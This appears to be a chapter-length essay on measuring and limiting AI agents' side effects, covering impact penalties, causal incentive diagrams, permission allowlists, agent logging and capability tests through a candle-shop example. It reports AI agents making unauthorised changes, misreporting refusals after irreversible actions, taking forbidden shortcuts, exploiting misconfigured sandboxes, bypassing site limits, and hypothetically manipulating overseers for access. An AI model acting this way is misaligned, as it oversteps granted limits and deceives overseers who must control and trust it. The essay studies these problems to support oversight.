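This is a success for a penalty with no information about green cells. But a much cruder penalty, which only counted changed cells, led to fewer side effects in two of the three worlds where nothing moves by itself, though the agent earned less reward. In such worlds, a changed cell is usually the agent's doing. The crude penalty failed only in the world where cells appeared at random. There, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

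Other results are hard to explain. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld results. With a high enough $\lambda$, the agent stopped moving.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers have done little to apply either formula to agents that run on language models. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that impact measures suit only fairly simple environments, because they require observable states and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe. In the closest adaptation, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati keep the form of the penalty but replace the $Q$-values with scores from outside evaluators.

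Most recent work instead looks for side effects directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent may also comment on a linked internal ticket that the user never mentioned. For each task, the researchers wrote down the set $A$ of changes the user had authorised. A program then compares it with the set $W$ of changes the agent made, and the side effects are whatever is left over:

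$$W \setminus A$$

Across 11 models, 15.2% of 2,211 runs included at least one unauthorised change. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most tasks. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the rates may be out of date.

The average also mixes two problems. When a request was ambiguous, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when there are two, any change before asking counted as a violation, and models committed violations in 38.8% of runs. On the other tasks, they did so in 8.4% of all runs and 4.1% of runs that achieved the goal. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the item was part of a series or had related items in another tool.

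SABENCH does not count actions that only read data, so it would leave out the shop agent's visits to the rival's website. It also measures whether the user authorised a change, not how much harm the change did.

Many other benchmarks check only that the requested result exists. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) points out that an agent can pass such a check even if it also creates a duplicate record or edits something unrelated. The researchers reviewed every change in more than 5,800 runs and found duplicates on 2 of 200 tasks for one type of agent and none for the other. They name AppWorld and AutomationBench as benchmarks that do test for unintended changes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate review of each run for unrequested effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, because a scoring guide can't list every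 way a task might go wrong.

Runs in which the agent fails or claims to have refused the task need checking too. *LegacyWorld* (2026) runs each task on a fresh virtual machine and records what the agent left behind, whether or not the agent succeeded. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused the task.

In this work, reversibility remains a judgement about individual actions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has reviewers consider whether an effect is reversible, whether it reaches outsiders and how important the affected system is. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring reachability. It starts an agent in one of 50 situations where an earlier agent has done harm, and tests whether the new agent can repair the damage within 15 or 50 steps.

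### The list returns

The option measures don't need a list of forbidden changes, but someone still has to decide what counts as a state. If a state includes the position of every air molecule, no agent can restore an earlier one, so every action looks irreversible. If all possible conditions of the world count as the same state, no action appears to have any impact. Krakovna wants the coarsest description that still captures the differences people care about, which is another case of coarse-graining. A description that leaves out the rival's stock would miss the shop agent's effect on the rival.

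The choice also affects how the penalty grows with the damage. Krakovna and colleagues rejected the yes-or-no test partly because it penalises an agent equally for breaking one vase or a hundred. With 100 vases, each intact or broken beyond repair, there are $2^{100}$ possible states. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Breaking all of them puts every state but one out of reach, so the penalty is almost exactly 1, only twice as large for a hundred times the damage. Averaging over 100 auxiliary goals, one for each intact vase, would give a sensible penalty of 0.01 per broken vase, but the designers would need a list of the vases.

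Random goals don't seem to avoid this, even though nobody has to choose them. Turner and colleagues drew them over gridworlds that contained little besides crates, vases, people and switches, so the designers had already left out nearly everything that doesn't matter. For more realistic settings, Turner and colleagues suggest a few goals related to the task, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets, and someone would have to pick those.

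Krakovna said on AXRP that it is "probably not possible" for a measure to be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. In an example from Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the loss may be serious. The physical event is the same in both cases, so a measure can only tell them apart by taking people's preferences into account. Krakovna would put those preferences into the description of states, or into weights that make some lost options count for more than others.

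Krakovna is unsure whether a separate impact measure is useful if people have to teach an AI their values anyway, but thinks a separate penalty might be easier for people to inspect. Naiff and Goel argue that impact is easier to learn than value because people agree about it more. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Errors towards caution also make the AI only somewhat less useful. The argument about agreement is convincing for invasions but less so for the candle shop, whose owner and rival could easily disagree about whether a few hundred page visits matter.

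### Whether an outside overseer could compute the number

Both formulas are meant for an agent to use in its own planning. To calculate either one independently, the shop's owner would need a description of the possible states, a model of how customers and rivals respond to each action, and a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The agent could supply all three, but the owner would then depend on the agent's estimate of its own impact, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's billion variables.

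An overseer can measure lost options better in a test environment than in the shop, where nobody can rerun what the customers do. A virtual machine has a complete record of its own files and settings, and the overseer can run it twice from the same starting point, once with the agent's action and once without, and then try to repair the difference.

For a deployed agent, a simpler option is to label each tool call by whether someone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a classifier that does this from written records about each tool, without querying a model, but people still have to judge what those records should contain. The labels can be wrong in both directions. Deleting a database might be labeled irreversible when a backup exists elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026) lists fetching a web page among the actions that never need undoing, but the rival's wax order resulted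 from a web page fetch.

With such labels, outsiders can calculate an upper limit on the chance that an agent triggers an irreversible action before its task ends. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this using logs of past runs. The limit holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for any agent whose actions pass through the same filter. The researchers tested one such filter with a scripted agent and three open-weight language models. The shop's owner could use such a limit for wire transfers and deleted files, but first has to decide which actions count as irreversible.

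Outsiders can also estimate an agent's *empowerment*, which is how much control its actions give it over what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this from logged runs, without choosing any goals. But empowerment covers only what the agent itself can do, so it doesn't measure what anyone else has lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and creates another, for example by replacing the sushi on the belt with a vase.

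## Picking variables from a causal model of the task

Impact penalties apply to any change or lost option, regardless of the agent's task. The candle shop's owner knows the task and can use that knowledge to work out what the agent's emails affect and which of those effects influence the agent's score. If customers' beliefs can raise sales and sales raise the score, the agent has an incentive to influence those beliefs.

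### Drawing the shop as a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such reasons with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A decision node represents a choice the agent makes, and a utility node represents a quantity the agent tries to maximise. All other nodes are chance nodes. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

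In the shop, the decision is which emails to send this month, and the utility is the month's sales score. The main path is

$$\text{emails} \to \text{customers' beliefs} \to \text{purchases} \to \text{sales score}.$$

Another arrow runs from emails to complaints. One runs from purchases to the rival's revenue, because some customers would otherwise have bought from the rival. An arrow also runs from December demand to purchases, but the agent's actions don't affect December demand.

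Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* by a thought experiment. Take the agent's best decision, but give one variable $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if this changes the expected score, whichever of its best policies it follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

For example, suppose the agent sends its best email, but customers end up with the beliefs a duller email would have given them. If expected sales fall as a result, the agent has an incentive to control customers' beliefs.

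They prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the score, so there is no incentive. They also show that whenever the path exists, some set of numerical relationships that fits the diagram produces the incentive. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, while a missing path rules it out, provided the diagram is right.

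| Variable | Do the emails affect it? | Does it affect the score? | Incentive possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purchases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints | Yes | Not until the owner sets a limit | Not until the owner sets a limit |
| Rival's revenue | Yes | No | No |
| December demand | No | Yes | No |

The complaints row changes once the owner enforces the limit of three per thousand. Enforcing the limit creates a path from complaints to the score, because complaints then determine how many emails the agent can send later in the month.

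Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects, such as the effect on the rival's revenue, from their definition of an incentive to control. Even if every good email policy cost the rival a third of its income, the agent would have no incentive to control that income. An owner who monitored only the variables the agent has an incentive to control would miss the loss.

So the diagram is more useful for deciding how to watch a variable than for deciding what to ignore. If the agent has a reason to steer a variable, the owner needs a measurement the agent can't easily influence, such as phoning a few customers to ask what they thought the offer was. An ordinary estimate of the rival's revenue is enough, because the agent gains nothing by distorting it. That would change if someone started penalising the agent for the rival's losses.

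### Removing the incentive to work through a variable

An owner may also want to remove the system's incentive to influence a variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests this for variables it calls *delicate*, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. One example is a person's political beliefs. Nobody should have to specify which beliefs a recommender ought to encourage, but its designers can still stop rewarding it for changing them.

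Let $Z$ be the delicate variable and $\bar a$ a default action. The designers score each action $a$ as if $Z$ had developed the way it would have under the default:

$$\max_a \ \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

The action can still earn reward along every other causal path. In the simplest test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the route, so pushing them gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route. Unlike an agent with an impact penalty, it does not try to keep the person where they were.

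Farquhar and colleagues then simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Stability seems hard to prove, according to Farquhar and colleagues, and someone still has to measure the preferences.

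In the candle shop, suppose an honest email about the discount brings in $1,000. Adding the false line "we are closing down" brings in another $400 from customers who believe it. If the owner calculates the score as though customers' belief that the shop is closing had stayed at its usual level, both emails score $1,000. The lie then neither raises nor lowers the agent's score, and the agent might still include it because marketing emails often do.

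The owner also has to split "customers' beliefs" in two, because holding all beliefs fixed would include the belief that there is a discount, and then no email could sell anything. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of dividing the world into variables among the obstacles to using their method. Another is estimating the score, which depends on what customers would have done with beliefs they didn't have. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the score, but designers can calculate it in a simulator or make further assumptions.

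### Asking people about the changes that matter

Unlike both of those methods, which start with the agent's incentives, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) starts with the agent's plans. The agent has an accurate model of how its actions change each feature of its surroundings. Each feature is free (the user doesn't mind if it changes), locked, or unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, and it may ask the user about $k$ of them.

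1. Pretend that every unknown feature is free, and find the best plan. List the unknown features this plan would change.
2. Lock some of the listed features and find the best plan again. Add any new features that it would change.
3. Repeat for every subset of the list until the list stops growing. No answer about a feature that is still missing from it could alter the agent's best plan.
4. For each set of $k$ questions about listed features, calculate the worst-case regret.
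5. Ask the set with the lowest regret, then follow the best plan that changes only free features.

In the paper's example, a robot has to switch something off in an office. Its quickest plan dirties a carpet. If it may not change the carpet, it would move a box and open a door, and if it may not move that box either, it would move another. The list therefore contains the carpet, two boxes and the door. A third box and another door are not on the list, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. A shortcut also lets it skip 11 of the 16 subsets of the four listed variables.

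The regret of a set of questions $q$ compares it with the best alternative in the least favourable case. Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of plan $\pi$ and $F(\pi)$ the unknown features it changes. Then

$$\text{regret}(q) = \max_{\pi:\,|F(\pi)| \le k} \left[ V(\pi) - V^*\big(q \cap F(\pi)\big) \right],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the best plans found in the first three steps, and $V^*(S)$ is the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features outside $S$.

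Suppose the shop agent can ask two questions and then carry out one plan. Changing both prices and photos would add $100 a week, changing prices alone $60, and changing the wax supplier $50. If the agent gets permission for none of these, it adds nothing.

| The agent asks about | Worst case | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices and photos | Only the supplier may change | $50 |
| Prices and supplier | Prices and photos may change | $40 |
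| Photos and supplier | Prices and photos may change | $100 |

The agent should ask about prices and the supplier, even though its best plan involves prices and photos.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small grid with ten carpets. The method matched an exhaustive search for the best questions and took less time. It outperformed simpler ways of choosing questions by the most when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Since they fixed the number of questions in advance, these tests don't show how many questions the method saves.

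A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, counts the questions a robot must ask when it starts with no plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. With 10 to 14 carpets of unknown status, it needed roughly 1.5 to 3 questions on average. The number depends on the order of the questions. Suppose two plans both require a price change, and one also needs new photos while the other needs a new supplier. If the owner has a 50% chance of allowing the price change and a 60% chance of allowing each of the others, asking about the price first takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with the photos or the supplier takes 2.24.

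This approach covers side effects that the incentive criterion leaves out. A dirty carpet doesn't help the robot reach the switch, so no causal path runs through it to the objective. The robot still asks about the carpet because a good plan would dirty it. The shop agent would likewise ask about the rival's wax if that were one of its features, but it would be asking the owner, who may not mind.

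### Who draws the diagram

All three methods need someone to supply the variables and arrows. If the owner leaves out the rival's stock, none of the methods can take it into account.

A missing arrow can put a variable in the wrong group. The shop's diagram leaves out the fact that spam complaints get the shop's later emails diverted, which gives the agent a reason to keep complaints low even if the owner sets no limit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method must know the causal relationships, and that diagrams don't represent changing relationships well. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. Some arrows, such as the one from purchases to the score, are easy to draw because designers built those relationships in. The arrows between customers and rivals are harder to establish, for the same reasons that effects are hard to attribute in deployment data.

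A language model could draft the diagram. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, tested this on 292 academic papers that each included a human-drawn causal graph. Models tried to reconstruct the graph from the rest of the text. The best overall, Claude Opus 4.5, recovered about 57% of the variables and 31% of the links, weighted by importance, even though the researchers told it how many variables to find. Its proposals were mostly sound, with a precision of 97% for variables and 85% for links. Stronger models have come out since, but omissions like these are awkward for an overseer, who can check a proposed link much more easily than notice a missing one.

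*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that language models should help with data and explain methods but never supply the arrows in a causal graph, which should come from data, stated assumptions and experts. This rule is sensible for science but may be too strict for a shop owner whose alternative is a list of variables written from memory. A model's draft could at least add to that list.

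A draft causal model can be useful even when nobody knows whether it is complete. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), agents drew a causal influence diagram of their task, consulted it before acting, and revised it as they went. In a test with harmful code, an agent running on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with the diagram, 31% with an ordinary safety prompt and 18% with neither. On harmless phone tasks, some agents completed up to 14% fewer with the diagram, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading text messages. A program checked each diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but it couldn't check for missing variables.

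Researchers might also extract a causal diagram from the agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment works, and that researchers can recover this knowledge from its policy. However, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes, because the same behaviour can fit several internal models that lead to different actions in a new situation.

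### Which objective belongs in the utility node

The designers of a recommender trained to maximise clicks know what to put in the utility node. This is harder to know for the shop agent, a language model that developers trained on many signals before the owner typed "raise sales". It may pursue sales, the owner's approval or something nobody wrote down, and it may not pursue any of them consistently.

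Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal they have been given. Their score compares a model's actual result $R$ with the result of random choices, $R_0$, and the best result its measured abilities allow, $R^*$:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R^*] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

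A model scores 0.5 if it builds a 16.5 cm tower of blocks when random choices would build 15 cm and full use of its abilities would build 18 cm. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks. They often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The incentive criterion assumes that an agent makes the best possible decision, so it may predict steering that an agent never attempts because it doesn't fully use its abilities.

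Behaviour can also suggest goals that nobody gave the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes to a goal square. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The likelier explanation is that keys usually matter in puzzles, but an observer might conclude that the model's goal was to collect them.

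There is some evidence that the paths available to an objective affect what current agents do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style computing tasks that had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team. In most versions the rules forbade the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut led to success, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. A diagram of the task would have predicted the direction of that rise, but not its size or which models would account for it.

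A single goal may be the wrong thing to put in the node. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked the open model Qwen2.5-32B to choose between losing an assigned goal and doing harm. They first estimated how important it rated each goal and how severe it rated each harm. The sum of these two effects explained over half the variation in held-out choices. But the balance shifted with the presentation. A fictional setting moved the model towards refusal, while requiring a tool call instead of free text made harmful actions more common.

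More tests of this kind may not show which objective a model has. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model can detect when someone is evaluating it, a limited set of observations may fit more than one objective. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that none of its experiments could show that a deceptive objective belonged to the model itself rather than to its instructions.

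The owner can draw the diagram more than once, using a different utility node each time. If the utility node is sales, the path runs through customers' beliefs. Changing it to the owner's approval adds a path through the agent's weekly report to the owner's beliefs about sales. The agent may then have a reason to make the report look good, so the owner should check it against the bank statement.

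## Watching capabilities and permissions instead of effects

The candle shop's owner can't list everything the agent might change, but they know what they gave it on the first day: an email account, a web browser, a payment card and the ability to change the website. The agent can affect customers, suppliers or rivals only through these four things or through something it got by using them. This is a reason to watch causes instead of effects, because effects multiply as they spread, while the means of producing them are fewer and somebody usually had to decide to provide them.

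### Working back from the effects

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, built a plan for auditors on this idea. They wrote it in 2023 at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their framework starts with a system's effects on the world and works back through what produced them. In simplified form:

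$$\text{effects} \leftarrow \text{behaviour} \leftarrow \text{affordances, capabilities, propensities} \leftarrow \text{training}$$

Suppose a supplier delivers 3,000 rubber gloves that the shop doesn't need. The behaviour that caused this effect was the agent's email ordering them. The agent could send it because it had a mailbox (an affordance) and knew how to write an order (a capability). It may also have picked up a *propensity*, or tendency, in training to buy in bulk when it is unsure. Earlier causes include the data and computing power used in training, the developer's security, and the rules that govern the developer. An auditor who finds a problem at any of these points can act before the gloves arrive.

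Sharkey and colleagues single out affordances because people can control them through decisions about deployment, training and security. Their definition of affordances includes tools, the number of people a system interacts with, and any program that feeds one model's output into another. If a developer sells the same shop agent to ten times as many shops, the agent's affordances grow even though its code stays the same.

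Their main recommendation is that auditors examine any proposal to widen a system's affordances, with a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. They also want developers to release systems in stages, giving trusted testers access before the public. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in a similarly limited way, using the model heavily itself and offering it only to certain customers.

### Three meanings of "can"

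Whether the shop agent "can" telephone a customer depends on which affordances we assume it has, so Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability.

| Capability | What the system could do | Example from the candle shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual | Right now, with the affordances it has | Email the 4,000 past customers |
| Reachable | With those affordances and any others it could get from here | Telephone the customers, after opening an account with a calling service |
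| Absolute | With any affordances at all | Move money between the shop's bank accounts, if someone connected it to the bank |

Each kind includes the one above it:

$$\text{contextual} \subseteq \text{reachable} \subseteq \text{absolute}$$

A trained model in storage that no computer has loaded has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual or reachable capability. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a model like GPT-4 that can't add two six-digit numbers on its own. If it has a browser, it can find an online calculator and get the right answer.

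Training can greatly raise a model's absolute capabilities while the model has almost no affordances. A new tool adds affordances without changing absolute capabilities. When the owner connects the payment card, the agent's contextual and reachable capabilities grow, but the model is the same one the developer tested, and those tests may never have involved a payment card.

An owner can change a system's absolute capabilities without retraining the model. Sharkey and colleagues treat a model's standing instructions and the databases it consults as part of the system, because a model can learn from what it reads. If somebody pastes a manual for hacking software into the instructions, the system may gain skills that the model alone didn't have. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore repeat the tests after such a change.

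### Refusal by default

Computer security researchers had reached a similar position by 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder explained that to prove a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to do this for a large system, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, which they described as warnings, not absolute rules.

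One of these, *fail-safe defaults*, is the argument for allowlists. A system should refuse every request unless someone has given permission, because people make mistakes, and mistakes are easier to notice in an allowlist than in a blocklist. An agent gets stuck if its owner leaves a legitimate action off an allowlist, and the owner soon hears about it, whereas the agent can carry out a harmful action missing from a blocklist and nobody may notice. A Claude model's rules failed in this second way when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

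Yudkowsky made the same point about impact measures. A list of variables that an AI must not disturb is a blocklist, so it becomes less reliable when the AI gains the ability to affect something new, even if the list was complete when it was written.

Saltzer and Schroeder add the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the access the job requires. In their example, an airline's reservation agent can make or cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but can't print the full passenger list. If the police ask for that list, the request has to go to someone more senior.

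Engineers who build self-driving cars apply an allowlist to situations. A car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions they designed it to drive in, such as certain city streets, in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. Outside those conditions the car should stop safely or hand over to a person, so the engineers don't have to work out everything that could go wrong in snow. This works only if the car can tell when it has left its domain, which it can do by detecting snow or checking its position on a map. A shop agent can check which website it is on, but it has no equally reliable way to tell that a conversation about a late parcel has turned into one about a bereavement.

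### A permission table for the candle shop

An allowlist for the shop agent might look like this.

| Resource | The agent may | It therefore can't, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Write to customers who signed up for offers | Place orders with suppliers |
| Website | Edit text and photos on product pages | Change the checkout code |
| Prices | Change each price by up to 10% a month | Sell the beeswax range at half price |
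| Payment card | Pay two advertising platforms, up to $50 a day | Hire a freelancer |
| Browser | Read pages on ten named websites | Open an account or submit a form |
| Customer list | Read it | Delete it |

This removes several of the problems with the earlier list of channels. The agent can't open accounts or hire people, so it has far fewer ways to get new tools. With six permissions instead of 20 means of influence, there are $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each needs about an hour instead of two years. The table can also prevent effects that the owner has never thought of. If the rival's website isn't one of the ten, the agent never visits it, so the rival never orders the extra wax.

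The owner can also monitor the number of requests refused each day. If the agent keeps trying to open accounts, the owner learns what it would do with more freedom.

All of this requires a program that checks each request against the table, which Saltzer and Schroeder call *complete mediation*. Instructing the agent not to open accounts is no substitute, because the agent may ignore or misread the instruction. The program must also check current permissions. If the owner withdraws the payment card on Tuesday, a program that still relies on Monday's approval will let the next payment through. For risky actions such as refunds, the owner can require a person to confirm what the agent proposes.

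### What gets through a permission

To set prices, the agent needs to know what competitors charge, so the owner will probably add the rival's website to the ten. The agent then has permission to open the beeswax page every ten minutes, which again leads to surplus wax. The owner could limit the visits to one a day, but has no reason to without knowing about the problem. "Read web pages" is one row in the table, yet its effects depend on what each website does when somebody opens a page. On some sites, just opening a link confirms or cancels a subscription.

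The table doesn't cover persuasion either. Adding "Only three left" to a product page is an ordinary edit, and so is adding a false claim that beeswax candles clean the air. A permission controls whether the agent can publish text, but not what readers do next. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the related problem of keeping some control over information after releasing it. For example, someone who gives income details to a tax adviser doesn't want the adviser to pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Saltzer and Schroeder found that computer systems with such controls were rare and their mechanisms incomplete, even though those systems only had to track data, not influence.

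A system's reachable capabilities also extend beyond what its owner granted. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Even if O'Hara has no access now, O'Hara may be able to change who has access, or to change who can change it, and so on. An analyst would have to start with the permissions O'Hara has, add every permission O'Hara could get by using them, and repeat until the list stops growing. On one computer, the rules for granting access are at least written down. But the shop agent can write to 4,000 people, and no file records what those people would do for it if it asked.

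An agent can gain permissions even more directly through its owner. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can act only by talking to researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities are large although its contextual capabilities are tiny. In everyday use, an agent can gain permissions without manipulation, as when it truthfully reports that it could sell more candles with a larger advertising budget and the owner agrees.

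Owners have good reasons to agree. With a table like the one above, Mona, the agent that ran the Stockholm café, could not have arranged electricity or outdoor seating, or ordered gloves. An owner can ask the agent to request permission for anything outside the table, but if it attempts 200 actions a day and 5% fall outside, the owner has ten requests to read every day. Many owners would soon approve requests without reading them, or add permissions to the table. Each new permission makes the agent more useful and brings back some of the effects that the table excluded.

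### Taking permissions back

In 2026, two organisations that test AI systems narrowed permissions they had granted. The first was the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice in such tests, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

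The second was Anthropic itself. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its models had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. This remedy is blunt but probably effective while it lasts. It also limits research, because testers can't observe how a model behaves on the live web without giving it access.

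Both organisations acted only after something had gone wrong. The audit that Sharkey and colleagues propose would come before an affordance is widened, when it can still prevent harm. But an audit depends on somebody noticing that there is a decision to make, and once internet access is standard in tests, the next test that includes it doesn't look like a change.

AI systems sometimes gain access that nobody decided to give them. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic investigated over the summer, the models had internet access only because of a configuration mistake, so an audit of the planned affordances would have found nothing to worry about. Anthropic has since started to monitor for internet access directly. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects, in real time, when a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries aggressively to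 probe or escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal evaluations. In those run inside its own sandbox tools, which isolate a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach something it shouldn't. It did find several sandboxes that people had misconfigured, and models that had used the gaps, though this did not compromise any outside system. An owner should therefore compare an agent's documented permissions with what it can actually access, for example by trying to open a forbidden website from the agent's account.

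### Identifying agents and recording what they do

Only the owner learns anything from a permission table. The rival and the Philadelphia police did not know that the actions affecting them involved an AI agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to share such knowledge more widely. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

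The first is an *agent identifier*, a mark on an agent's output showing that an AI agent produced it. For a request to a website, this can be a line of text that the browser sends with it. The identifier can identify a particular agent or show only that some agent is involved. It can also link to an *agent card*, with information about the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams. The regulator finds the identifier in the transactions, looks up the card, and asks the company that operates the agent to investigate or shut it down.

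If the candle shop's agent had identified itself with each page request, the rival could have left those visits out of the count and ordered the right amount of wax. No monitor of the owner's could have given the rival that information. Nobody at the candle shop would have had to think of the rival's stock, because the rival, who did know about it, would have known which visits came from the agent. This works only if the rival checks the identifier and the agent's operator is honest. Users who want to deceive can remove some kinds of mark, and Chan and colleagues think unique identifiers may need cryptography to prove where an agent comes from.

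*Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's activity as it happens. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, because each check must be made immediately. Chan and colleagues suggest using it to see whether the prices that different agents set move together, which could reveal collusion that no single agent's record would show. They also suggest flagging unusual influence, such as a very large payment or an agent that runs many other agents, and pausing the activity until the user confirms it.

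*Activity logs* help people investigate problems they recognise only later. Tracing a slow effect requires logs that outlast the agent, and tracing one that spreads across agents requires combining their logs. Keeping them raises a privacy problem, because a full record of what an agent does for someone is close to a record of that person's life. Business customers in particular want assurances that nobody stores their data. In 2024, some providers already offered to keep no logs, though Google's version kept them for 72 hours. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip, by which time logs kept for 72 hours would have been deleted. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping more detailed records where the risk is higher, and showing most people who consult them only summaries or records without names.

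Adoption is uneven. Software for building agents already logged some actions in 2024, and Anthropic's new classifier does the kind of real-time monitoring Chan and colleagues had in mind. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own work in detail, which arguably makes them easier to follow than human employees, but it concludes that visibility into agents remains limited, partly because of their speed and scale. Identifiers require agreement between companies, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support them so that people know when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable. Two years later, Anthropic still could not reliably tell which of the requests it received came from the same agent.

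Chan and colleagues also recognise that none of the three measures shows when an agent has started other agents, and in 2024 no other method did either. The three measures also miss agents that people run themselves, although the firms that rent out computing power might notice a very large operation.

### What capability tests can rule out

If permissions leak and records arrive late, an overseer may prefer to know that the system can't do the dangerous thing at all. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as writing a working attack on a server, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can't conclusively show that an ability is absent. Suppose a model fails at a task 300 times in a row. By the rule of three, its success rate on attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. That estimate no longer applies if somebody finds a better prompt, adds a tool or trains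 the model a little further, as may still happen.

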